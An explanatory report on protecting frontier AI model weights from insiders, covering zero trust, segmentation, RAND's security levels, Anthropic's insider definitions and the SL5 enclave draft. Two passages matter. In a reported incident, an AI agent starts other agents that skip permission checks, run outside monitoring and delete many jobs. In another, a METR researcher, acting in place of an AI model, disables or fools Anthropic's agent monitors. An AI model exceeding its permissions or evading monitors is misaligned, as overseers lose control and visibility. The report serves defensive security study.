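# Zero trust and the theft of AI model weights by people with access

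## What do "assume breach" and "zero trust" mean for model weights?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. A large language model multiplies its input by billions of these numbers, and their values determine what it can do. After training, the weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who copies those files and has suitable hardware can run the model. Zero trust is a way of designing computer networks so that being inside a company's network doesn't by itself give a person or machine any access. The system checks each request separately. Designers who follow the companion principle, "assume breach", plan as though an attacker were already inside. Both ideas come from corporate security, and the developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, have adopted them to protect their weights from theft.

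### What the file is and where it sits

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND cited an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes, and expected later models to be substantially larger. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, about what a cheap external drive holds. RAND thought this size helps defenders, because a company can notice or block a transfer of terabytes more easily than the theft of a short document.

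Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. To do this, an operator loads the weights from storage into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the model's calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A frontier model is generally too big for one accelerator, so each instance runs across several. A service with millions of users needs many instances, each with a complete set of weights. Training adds more copies because the software saves snapshots of the weights in case a machine fails.

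A developer therefore has to protect its model in many places, because a thief needs only one poorly guarded copy. RAND lists five settings: training; research on the trained model, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples); the company's own internal use; the public service offered over the internet; and installations that a separate organisation runs on its own premises. Much of this happens in cloud companies' data centres, and a large developer may rent from several of them. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on protecting weights, said that developers sometimes still kept copies on researchers' own machines and laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

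Model weights are worth stealing because running a model costs far less than making one. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, not counting the data and research behind them. A thief avoids those costs and needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would cover more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because it is small enough to memorize and many engineers need to know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights anyway.

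The developer loses control of the model as well as money. Thiergart points out that a thief can remove the safety training added before release, and that the developer has no say over who uses the model or for what. Anyone running a private copy also escapes the monitoring that the public service applies to its customers.

### From the firewall to zero trust

For decades a company's main defence was its perimeter, a firewall between the internal network and the internet. Staff who logged in from inside could reach a broad range of systems. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the standard guidance from the US standards agency NIST, points out that once attackers get past the perimeter, nothing hinders their movement inside it. Security staff call it lateral movement when an attacker goes from the first machine they control to others on the same network.

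Objections to perimeter security are older than the name "zero trust". In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers, publicised "de-perimeterisation", or giving up trust based on network location. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coined "zero trust" in 2010. Swartz (2025), in *What to Expect When Starting Out With Microsegmentation*, notes that Kindervag's second report on zero trust, *Build Security Into Your Network's DNA*, already discussed its link to dividing up the network. Swartz, whose employer sells tools for such division, says zero trust is impossible without it. Rose and colleagues are less categorical. They describe dividing the network as one of three approaches, alongside identity rules and software-controlled networks, and expect a full design to draw on all three.

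Google came to a similar design independently. After intruders took trade secrets from Google and other leading American companies in the phishing campaign known as Operation Aurora, Google built BeyondCorp, which abolished the privileged internal network. Employees can work from anywhere, and the system judges each request by the user and the device. The US government followed in January 2022, when the White House budget office told civilian agencies to move to zero trust. The country's cybersecurity agency has since published guidance on how to do it.

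CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025) gives the plainest wording of "assume breach": designers should presume that breaches will occur and that their networks are already compromised, and should aim to minimise the damage. A security team protecting model weights therefore starts by assuming that an attacker already controls some machine in the office, then works out what stands between that machine and the weights.

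### One request, step by step

Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate decisions about access, request by request and with the least privilege necessary, on a network that one regards as compromised. They break it into seven tenets. In plain words:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication gets the same protection, wherever on the network it starts.
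3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the fewest privileges that the task requires.
4. The rules for access take account of changing facts: who is asking, the state of the device, past behaviour, time and place.
5. The company monitors the condition of all its devices and gives none of them a free pass.
6. Checks on identity and permission come before access, and can come again during it.
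7. The company gathers as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve the rules.

They present these as an ideal that few organisations will fully meet, and expect most to combine zero trust with perimeter defence.

Three components put the tenets into practice. The policy engine applies the rules to decide whether to allow access. The policy administrator carries out the decision by setting up or closing the connection. The policy enforcement point allows or blocks the user's traffic, and is often split between an agent program on the user's laptop and a gateway in front of the resource. Rose and colleagues give the example of a laptop requesting access to a human-resources database. The same steps apply to a service for testing an unreleased model.

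Suppose an engineer opens the testing tool on a company laptop. The agent catches the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine runs a "trust algorithm" over five kinds of input:

- the request itself, including the software that made it
- the record of who the engineer is and what privileges the company has assigned
- the known state of the laptop, such as whether its software is up to date
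- the minimum conditions that the resource's owners have set, for instance a second login factor
- intelligence about attacks in progress elsewhere

The engine logs its decision. If it approves the request, the administrator sends the connection details, such as a network address and a session key, to the agent and the gateway. The two then connect, and encrypted data starts to flow. The connection closes when the work is done, or sooner if the session times out, the engineer fails a repeat login or a security alert comes in.

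The same person can have different levels of access at different times. In CISA's example, a user on a known company device during business hours may have more access than the same user after hours on an unknown device in a foreign country.

These components exchange instructions over a control plane, a channel separate from the one that carries the data. In a cloud, the term covers all the administrative systems that create machines, set permissions and change network rules. An attacker who controls these systems can rewrite the access rules, so the control plane needs at least as much protection as the weights.

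Once someone is through the gate, the enforcement point cannapply any further rules to what that person does beyond it. Rose and colleagues call the space behind the gate the implicit trust zone and compare it to an airport's boarding area, where passengers, crew and shop staff mix after clearing the same checkpoint. They advise making this zone as small as possible, which in practice means moving the gate close to the resource. If a developer's only gate is at the entrance to a data centre, every program running in that data centre is in the same trust zone as the weights.

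### Segmentation and the blast radius

Segmentation is the usual way to shrink that zone. It divides a network into parts and puts a guarded boundary round each.

Suppose a thief has a recruiter's password and control of the recruiter's laptop at a company with 300 servers. On a flat network, which has no internal boundaries, the laptop can connect to all 300, including those that store weights. The recruiter's password will not unlock most of them, but the thief can look for a server with an old flaw, or for an administrator's password left in a shared folder, and work from machine to machine towards the weights.

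On a segmented network, the same laptop can reach only the two servers the recruiter needs, one for email and one for job applications. The gateways block connections to the other 298 and log each attempt. Engineers call the set of systems that one compromised account or machine can harm its blast radius (CISA writes "blast area"), and here it has fallen from 300 servers to two. The thief could still attack the applications server and try to continue from there, but each further step would have to get through another gateway and would give the defenders another chance to notice.

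CISA distinguishes macro-segmentation, which separates large blocks such as development and production, from micro-segmentation, which draws boundaries around small groups of resources or single workloads. Macro-segmentation is simpler to manage, but in CISA's view it doesn't give enough control against current threats. Micro-segmentation also relies on more than network addresses. It can follow an application's workflow, so a segment's boundary shifts as machines start and stop. This suits AI companies, whose clusters change often.

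It takes a lot of work to set up. CISA advises doing it in phases: choosing a group of resources, finding everything they depend on, selecting a policy, and then deploying it. A company might first run the new policy in a permissive mode that flags violations without blocking them, because blocking a dependency that nobody wrote down will break something. The boundary can sit in network equipment, in software on each machine, in the layer that runs virtual machines or containers, or in the cloud company's own tools, and CISA expects most organisations to need a combination. Cloud tools tend to work only in the cloud they come from, so a developer that serves one model from three clouds may have to write and maintain the same boundary three times, and could make a mistake in each version.

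CISA also cautions that micro-segmentation supplements other defences rather than replacing them, and that designers should work out how an attacker might get round each boundary. The *Issue Brief* on foundational practices from the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' industry body, similarly recommends combining zero trust and segmentation with least privilege. It also recommends requiring two or more administrators to cooperate on any security-critical task. The Forum considers network controls still useful, but recommends that companies always combine them with checks on the person and the device.

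### RAND's scale, and where the leading companies stand

How useful these measures are depends on the attacker. Companies and journalists now discuss this using a scale from RAND's 2024 study. The study drew on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and frontier AI companies, and it lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at weights, in nine categories. Four categories are standard network security concerns: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining the access-control system and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI; access to closed networks and stray signals; physical entry; suppliers; and people. Under people, the study lists bribery, extortion, planting a candidate in a job, leverage over the organisation, and access that the organisation has approved.

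Zero trust mostly addresses the first four categories. It does much less against a break-in or a bribe, and RAND stresses that investing against one category does not make up for a gap in another.

The experts then scored each vector from 1 to 5 on how likely a single operation using it would be to succeed against an average technology company, with a separate score for each of five classes of attacker. RAND presents the scores as rough averages of opinion. Eight vectors looked infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. RAND derived five Security Levels from the five classes. Each level should stop one class of attacker and all weaker ones. Every level includes a zero trust requirement, graded by the four stages of the US government's maturity model.

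| Level | Attackers it should stop | Zero trust stage | Independent layers of security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Traditional | No set number |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Initial | No set number |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Advanced | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Optimal | 4 |
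| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Optimal, with stored weights on a completely isolated network | 8 |

RAND first includes insiders in its threat model at SL3. It leaves them out at SL2, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. It groups insiders with criminal syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

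RAND offers the levels as a reference for discussion and says they are not a compliance standard. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024.

The newest evidence on the leading companies' security is second-hand. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same placing, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps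 Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3. All three articles retell the *Financial Times* report, so their agreement adds little.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a separate assessment from earlier in 2026, gives better support. It describes the frontier companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3, with some measures nearer SL4. Its main example is Anthropic, which lets only approved programs run on certain systems and caps outgoing data. Anthropic enforces the cap in the network, whereas SL4 calls for enforcing it in hardware. In May 2025, Thiergart had guessed that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. Together, these estimates suggest slow progress towards SL3 and perhaps slightly past it, but they come from different people with different information, and no company has published an audit that would show which level it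 has reached. Anthropic considers its own security work unfinished. On 30 November 2026 it delayed its next frontier model by six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if safety and security progress was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

The press accounts focus on foreign governments, which SL3 was never meant to stop. The phrase "at or just below" matters more for theft by people with access, because SL3 is the lowest level meant to withstand an insider. A company just below it has not yet met RAND's minimum for that threat.

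Zero trust also has a limit that a higher score in the zero trust column would not remove. It developed as a defence against an intruder who lands in the wrong place and has to move through the network, like the thief with the recruiter's laptop. CISA lists insider threats among the things that micro-segmentation helps to contain, which is fair for an employee who strays outside the job. But an engineer who runs the model for a living may not need to move anywhere. The request for the weights comes from the right person, on a registered device, during working hours, so the policy engine would probably approve it. Rose and colleagues accept that a malicious insider may still reach whatever the account allows.

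## Who already holds legitimate access to the weights?

Legitimate access differs widely between jobs. An engineer may be able to copy the weights file. A technician who replaces failed parts in a data centre may have no login but can touch the machine that holds the weights. A company needs different defences against each of them.

### Four kinds of access

The simplest kind of access is permission to read the weights, which lets an account open the stored file and copy its contents. A company can count the people with this permission fairly easily, because its storage system records which accounts have it.

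Permission to run code beside the weights is harder to classify. A researcher who fine-tunes a model may have no right to download the weights, but the program they run on the cluster needs the weights in accelerator memory. A program that can compute with the weights can often copy them elsewhere too, so the company depends on the limits it puts on the program. A customer who only sends prompts has much less access, because they can't run a program beside the weights, though they could use the text they get back for distillation (training another model to imitate the outputs).

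Administrative power means control over the systems that protect the weights, such as the account system, the encryption key store, the control plane and the logs. An administrator without permission to read the weights may still be able to grant that permission to a colleague or a spare account. An administrator who also controls the logs might be able to delete the evidence.

Physical access means being able to reach the machines. A stolen drive is of little use if its data are encrypted and the key is elsewhere. A machine in use is more exposed, because accelerators ordinarily compute with decrypted weights.

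Companies rarely publish who holds which permission. The table gives what each job would normally call for, and practice will differ between developers.

| Group | Read the weights | Run code beside them | Administer the guards | Touch the machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | Some, for their own projects | Most | No | No |
| Infrastructure engineers | Often | Yes | In part | Rarely |
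| Security administrators | Seldom, but may be able to grant it | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely |
| Executives | Seldom | Seldom | Through orders to staff | Through orders to staff |
| Contractors | Seldom | Depends on the job | Some IT contractors | Some maintenance contractors |
| Outside evaluators | Not by default | Sometimes | No | No |
| Cloud company's engineers | Not by default | Sometimes, on the same machines | Over the underlying cloud | Some |
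| Data-centre technicians | No | No | No | Yes |

Infrastructure engineers probably have the most dangerous combination of access. To keep the clusters running, they need to start programs on the machines that hold the weights, and they often manage part of the permission system as well. A developer can restrict researchers' access more than engineers' without stopping the work. Anthropic (2026), in the published history of its safety policy, describes plans from October 2024 to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights, and to replace standing permissions with temporary ones. A researcher using such a tool can still run code beside the weights but can no longer simply copy the file.

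Executives need little technical access, but they can tell the people who have it what to do. A junior engineer may find it hard to refuse a request from the chief executive, even one that breaks the rules.

Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 contractors at outside vendors exchanged messages with Claude, Anthropic's model, to provide feedback for training. The figure comes from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's digest of the company's *Risk Report* (2026). Only the vendors had vetted these contractors, who had no access to the model's weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to several models, but they took no weights. The models included the restricted Mythos Preview, which remained accessible to them for about two weeks.

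Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a model meant for internal use only, which Anthropic calls Model 2 and which was somewhat more capable than its best model for customers at the time. Withholding a model from customers prevents attacks through the public service, but the staff who use and maintain it still need access.

AI agents now also work with staff credentials. In one incident in the blogger's digest, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and ran outside Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

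### Evaluators on the inside

Outside evaluators are a recent addition. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given access like that of employees to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners regulators station inside banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

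Earlier METR reviewers had much less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication. They had agreed to those terms before the October announcement. Reading a document poses almost no risk to the weights, but an outsider with a company account and a view of internal systems belongs in the same threat model as the staff.

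A visitor can quickly learn a lot about a company's defences. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Anthropic built these monitors to watch AI agents, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect a human thief. But the researcher left knowing how to get past an internal safeguard, as a departing employee also could.

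Employee-like access does not have to include the weights, because many employees don't have permission to read them. The added risk depends on which of the four kinds of access evaluators get. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to bring out hidden abilities has to run code in the same environment as the weights. One who only reads safety documents and interviews staff needs none of the four.

### Basic and sophisticated insiders

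In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, Anthropic draws one of the more explicit lines between insiders it tries to stop and insiders it does not. The policy requires a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

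In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic promised that models under ASL-3 would be highly protected against most attackers. It listed these as hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, internal employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Among insiders, the promise covered only "basic" ones, who have neither standing nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. "Sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access to such systems or can request temporary access, were out of scope.

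"Sophisticated" here refers to a person's access, not their skill. An unskilled employee who is allowed to request an hour on a machine with access to the weights counts as a sophisticated insider, while an expert hacker in the sales department counts as a basic one. The standard therefore covers employees who would have to break in to reach the weights, but not those whose jobs already give them access.

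Until 14 May 2025, the exclusion explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people working for a foreign government. Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote and gave its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the weapons scenarios behind ASL-3, the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It judged that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. ASL-3 also applied to models that could speed up AI research, where the feared harm was sabotage by the AI itself, which does not require theft.

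Even if few people could steal the weights, many could end up using them, which weakens the argument about weapons. One employee who posted the weights online would give an unguarded model to everyone with the hardware to run it. Anthropic may still be right that a jailbreak is the more likely route.

The exclusion also complicates the promise about outsiders. Criminal groups stayed in scope, and they often break in by taking over an employee's account. If that employee is a sophisticated insider, the criminals gain the same access as someone Anthropic has not promised to stop. Defences that detect a hijacked account, such as device checks, would still help, but limits on what the account can do might be too weak.

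Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which are much stricter about insiders. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The controls would apply to all employees and contractors, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit on its own to meeting these recommendations.

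Other frameworks mostly don't sort people into types. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) graded security partly by who could access a model's raw weights without a second person's involvement. One level removed that ability from everyone outside the core research team, with exceptions for business need. Later versions refer to RAND's Security Levels. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to running background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that manage that access. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on that chapter.

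The European wording is the most useful of these for dealing with people who have administrative power, because it covers them even if they have never opened the weights file. It is less clear about a cloud company's technician, who is neither an employee of the developer nor, in the ordinary sense, its contractor.

### The dispute over cloud staff

That gap led to a public argument in November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Claude would also run in Microsoft's data centres, as it already did in Amazon's and Google's. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy.

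Habryka started from the policy's promise to withstand corporate espionage teams, which on a plain reading includes teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies offered Claude in so many regions that its weights had to be in many ordinary data centres. A senior executive at one of them could order a team to take the weights and give it almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka thought a competent team with that access could extract the weights without great difficulty. If so, Anthropic wasn't protected against a kind of attacker it had promised to withstand. Habryka did not consider the arrangement especially reckless and objected mainly that Anthropic's practice didn't match its promise.

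Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections without exception to every environment where it deploys its models, including the clouds, but declined to discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no cloud company could extract the weights, even with executive backing. By Habryka's account, Clinton later answered briefly that the May 2025 amendment on sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

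The two replies are compatible, but together they amount to a weaker commitment than the first alone. Anthropic can apply the same protections everywhere and still leave a cloud executive out of scope if the executive counts as an insider.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, defended that reading. He cited CISA's definition of an insider, which is based on authorised access and includes vendors as well as employees. He argued that people with authorised access form a natural category because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons and because a company has its own motives for keeping the group small and vetted. The second reason fits cloud staff less well, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft choose them, while Anthropic chooses and vets its own employees.

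Habryka had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some security background, and said that none outside Anthropic read "insider" this way. Several chatbots also agreed with Habryka. Chatbot answers and a poll of one's own acquaintances are both weak evidence, but the policy's text is better support. It listed "internal employees" among the attackers in scope and dealt separately with models in a partner's environment, which had to meet the same criteria. The changelog's reason for the amendment also mentions only employees.

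The number of people left out depends heavily on the definition. Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people would be sophisticated insiders under Karnofsky's reading, whereas readers of the policy had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the cloud companies had authorised access to the weights, and thought that Anthropic's own staff outnumbered the outsiders in the category. Neither gave a count that others could check.

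They turned out to be counting different things. Habryka was counting people who could access the machines, because the policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights". Karnofsky had in mind people with permission to access the weights themselves. He said that even after asking around, it wasn't clear why the policy used the broader phrase.

This clarification helped Habryka's side more than Karnofsky's. If a sophisticated insider needs permission to access the weights, a technician who can only open the rack doesn't qualify, and neither does the technician's manager. They are therefore in scope, either as basic insiders or as part of a corporate espionage team, and Anthropic has to be able to stop them. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, but was not confident. Habryka also lowered his estimate, to hundreds of outsiders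 with both opportunity and motive, or perhaps only tens.

ASL-3 also excluded about ten non-state organisations with the resources of a state and the ability to devise new chains of attack from unknown software flaws, which might have covered Amazon and Google. Habryka answered that a company with physical control of the machines wouldn't need such attacks, and that if Amazon and Google counted among these organisations, it would be hard to keep the number to about ten.

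### Would a cloud company steal its customer's model?

Karnofsky also questioned the motive, doubting that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable. In a separate exchange, the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected more strongly that the theft would almost certainly be a felony, that executives could go to prison, and that the damage to Microsoft's market value would far exceed any gain.

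Habryka agreed that theft was unlikely but disagreed that it was implausible, comparing it to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, a fraud by a large company for what Habryka saw as a smaller prize. Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

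To show how the incentive might grow, Habryka imagined that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that stolen weights would raise its chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and that the chance of getting caught was below 10%. The expected gain is then 3% of the company's value (0.3 × 0.1). At a 10% risk of exposure, the company would break even on the theft if getting caught cost it 30% of its value. All the inputs are guesses, and the calculation leaves out Hodak's best point, that shareholders would collect most of the gain while particular executives faced prison.

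Both sides concentrated on theft ordered from the top. A technician or cloud engineer could also act alone, for a bribe or under threat, even if their employer had no motive. Karnofsky's reasonable doubts about corporate motive don't apply to this case. However, a lone technician would lack an executive's power to arrange access and suppress the records.

The exchange established that Anthropic claims no exemption for its cloud deployments and that its definition of a sophisticated insider was unclear even to someone who worked there. It left open whether cloud staff could take the weights. One participant cited Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed to keep its own personnel out of customers' data, and Habryka replied that current data-centre hardware couldn't withstand unlimited physical access. Clarifying the definition wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about engineering.

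Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify the point. The current version, from July 2026, still doesn't define "insider", and its recommendations about insiders don't mention cloud staff. It does recommend that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime should not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Google and Microsoft both build and host models, so they could eventually benefit from that exception, but no such regime exists.

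Anthropic also still uses the old distinction. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises Appendix 6.4 of the August 2026 report, in which Anthropic again includes corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 covers and excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use new chains of unknown flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently meet the higher standard needed to cover those attackers. It expects the problem to get harder as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is uneven.

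## How would a segmented system store and serve the weights?

Developers don't publish full plans of the systems that hold their weights, because thieves could use them, but the parts they have described form a fairly conventional design. One service stores the encrypted weights and another holds the keys. The model runs on a closed group of accelerators called the inference zone. Customers and researchers send work to this zone through separate gateways, and administrators manage the whole system from a control plane. The most demanding public version of this design is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from the industry task force that Thiergart co-leads.

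### From the store to the answer

Suppose a developer has trained a model whose weights take up two terabytes. The training cluster writes them to the storage service in encrypted form, so anyone who copies the files without the key cannot read the weights.

The storage service checks which account or machine is requesting the files and whether it has permission to read that model. It can also check where the request comes from. Anthropic rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, so a thief can't use a stolen login from their own machines. Anthropic also uses the cloud companies' policy tools to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its perimeter. In a strict version of the design, the files can be sent only to the inference zone and stay encrypted on the way.

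A separate service, with its own administrators, holds the encryption keys, so the people who manage the disks can't read the weights and the people who manage the keys don't have the encrypted files. If one team runs both services, encryption protects the weights from someone who steals a drive but does little to protect them from that team. Before it releases a key, the service checks the identity of the machine requesting it. A stricter service also requires attestation, a signed statement from the chip about the hardware and software it is running. A common type of key is only 32 bytes long, short enough to copy by hand, so a cap on outgoing data would not prevent its theft.

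The system next loads the weights onto accelerators. A model of this size might run on 16 of them, each holding 125 gigabytes. An ordinary processor in each server, called the host, fetches the files and feeds the accelerators. In the simplest set-up the host also decrypts the weights, so anyone who controls the host can read them. Thiergart and colleagues propose a design in which the host handles only encrypted data. Each accelerator keeps its keys in a protected component that the host can't reach. When encrypted data arrive, the accelerator shuts the host out of the memory it is about to use, then decrypts the data. It encrypts anything that has to leave before it lets the host back in. Because the model is split across 16 chips, the accelerators must constantly exchange intermediate results, and they encrypt these too.

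Machines in the inference zone accept connections only from a short list of services and can't open connections to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two recent changes of this kind, both basic zero trust measures. The company set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so engineers have to list each permitted destination. It also began requiring internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. Anthropic lists both changes among the results of a push that began in April 2026, so some of its clusters and services presumably worked without them until then.

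Customers reach the model through the public gateway, which checks their credentials and usage limits, forwards the prompt to a model server and returns the answer. Content filters can run at the same point. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers that read prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. The gateway lets only prompts in and only generated output out, and it has no command for fetching a file or opening a session on the server. An egress limit, a cap on outgoing data, is worth trying because an answer takes up a few kilobytes and the weights take up terabytes.

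Researchers need a different interface because their work requires more than exchanging text. Someone who wants to fine-tune the model submits training data, settings and perhaps new code. The interface tests the code, sends it to a reviewer and starts the job inside the zone. The new weights go straight to the encrypted store. The researcher gets the new model's name and a training report, and can then send the model prompts like anyone else.

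Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, is harder to accommodate because its recordings can be very large. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer produces 16,384 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, a complete recording takes about 3.3 megabytes per token (100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes), or 3.3 gigabytes for a document of a thousand tokens. If researchers could take such recordings out of the zone every day, a thief could hide much of the model among them. The analysis therefore has to run inside the zone, with only a summary leaving it. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this for research results in general. They also suggest removing a model's private reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary, to save bandwidth.

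All of these checks depend on settings in the control plane, which should accept only commands from a small number of administrators, after a fresh login and preferably a second person's approval.

### The weight enclave in the SL5 draft

The task force behind the draft is a nonprofit founded in March 2025. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5, RAND's top security level, by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 covers only what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's Jason Clinton and many others, but note that these people don't necessarily endorse the contents.

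They plan against an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They propose two boundaries, one inside the other. The outer boundary surrounds the SL5 Network, which covers research, training and the company's internal use of its models. This network can include several data centres and offices, joined by encrypted links, but has no connection to any outside network. The inner boundary surrounds the weight enclaves, which are isolated zones for every system that directly handles the most sensitive models' weights.

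Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability work happen inside an enclave. Ordinary programming, early experiments and lower-risk models stay outside it, in the wider SL5 Network. A model in the enclave can propose an experiment and send out the code as text, but the code runs in the wider network, on a confined machine with few privileges. This keeps unreviewed code, whether a person or a model wrote it, away from the weights.

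Only approved programs can run inside the enclave. Each must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature, and the accelerators themselves reject unsigned code. The draft also bans interactive coding, in which a researcher types commands into a live session and sees the result of each one. Researchers like this method because they can try an idea in seconds, but someone could use a live session to run unreviewed code near the weights, and a reviewer reading the log the next day could not stop it.

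Signatures alone don't prevent every leak. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", in which someone arranges several approved operations, each harmless alone, in an order that leaks data. They suggest that the chip's built-in software could accept only approved sequences of operations, or that developers could merge many small operations into larger blocks and verify each block as a whole. They list as an open question whether either remedy would work for the range of jobs that an enclave has to run.

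Each enclave has to fit in one physical facility. A developer may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly over a network. Any transfer too big for an enclave's egress limit has to travel on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across distant sites. The design doesn't yet specify how much space should separate an enclave from its surroundings, or whether it needs its own rack, room or building.

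The enclaves are described as "air-gapped", which normally means having no network connection at all. The SL5 Network as a whole fits that description, but an enclave has to receive code and requests from the wider SL5 Network and send answers back, so its boundary is a guarded gate. Someone who works inside the SL5 Network can therefore still send things to an enclave, and how well the design protects against that person depends on what the gate lets through.

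Data from outside pass through a further checkpoint, a staging area physically separate from the developer's internal systems, where software looks for poisoned training examples, jailbreaks and other hostile content. People then review at least a sample of what the software flags. Hostile data could cause a model to help with a theft, and a model that helps to write security code or run research is well placed to do so. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detection isn't good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

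The draft has a large gap as a guide to serving a model, because the SL5 Network has no public-facing systems and therefore no public gateway. The draft's main use case is a company close to automating AI research, whose best model is worth more for in-house research than as a product. A company that moved its best model into an enclave would have to stop selling access to it or keep a second copy somewhere less secure. Keeping a second copy would give up most of the enclave's benefit.

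### What the companies have in place

Anthropic has published the most detail about its own controls. Its February 2026 risk report, an April 2026 update, and the digest of its August report all list the same ten controls.

| Control | What it does | Where it acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egress limits | Slow down transfers out of sensitive environments | Edge of the zone |
| Second approver | Another employee must approve access to weights | Storage |
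| Storage restrictions | Stop anyone writing weights outside the perimeter | Storage |
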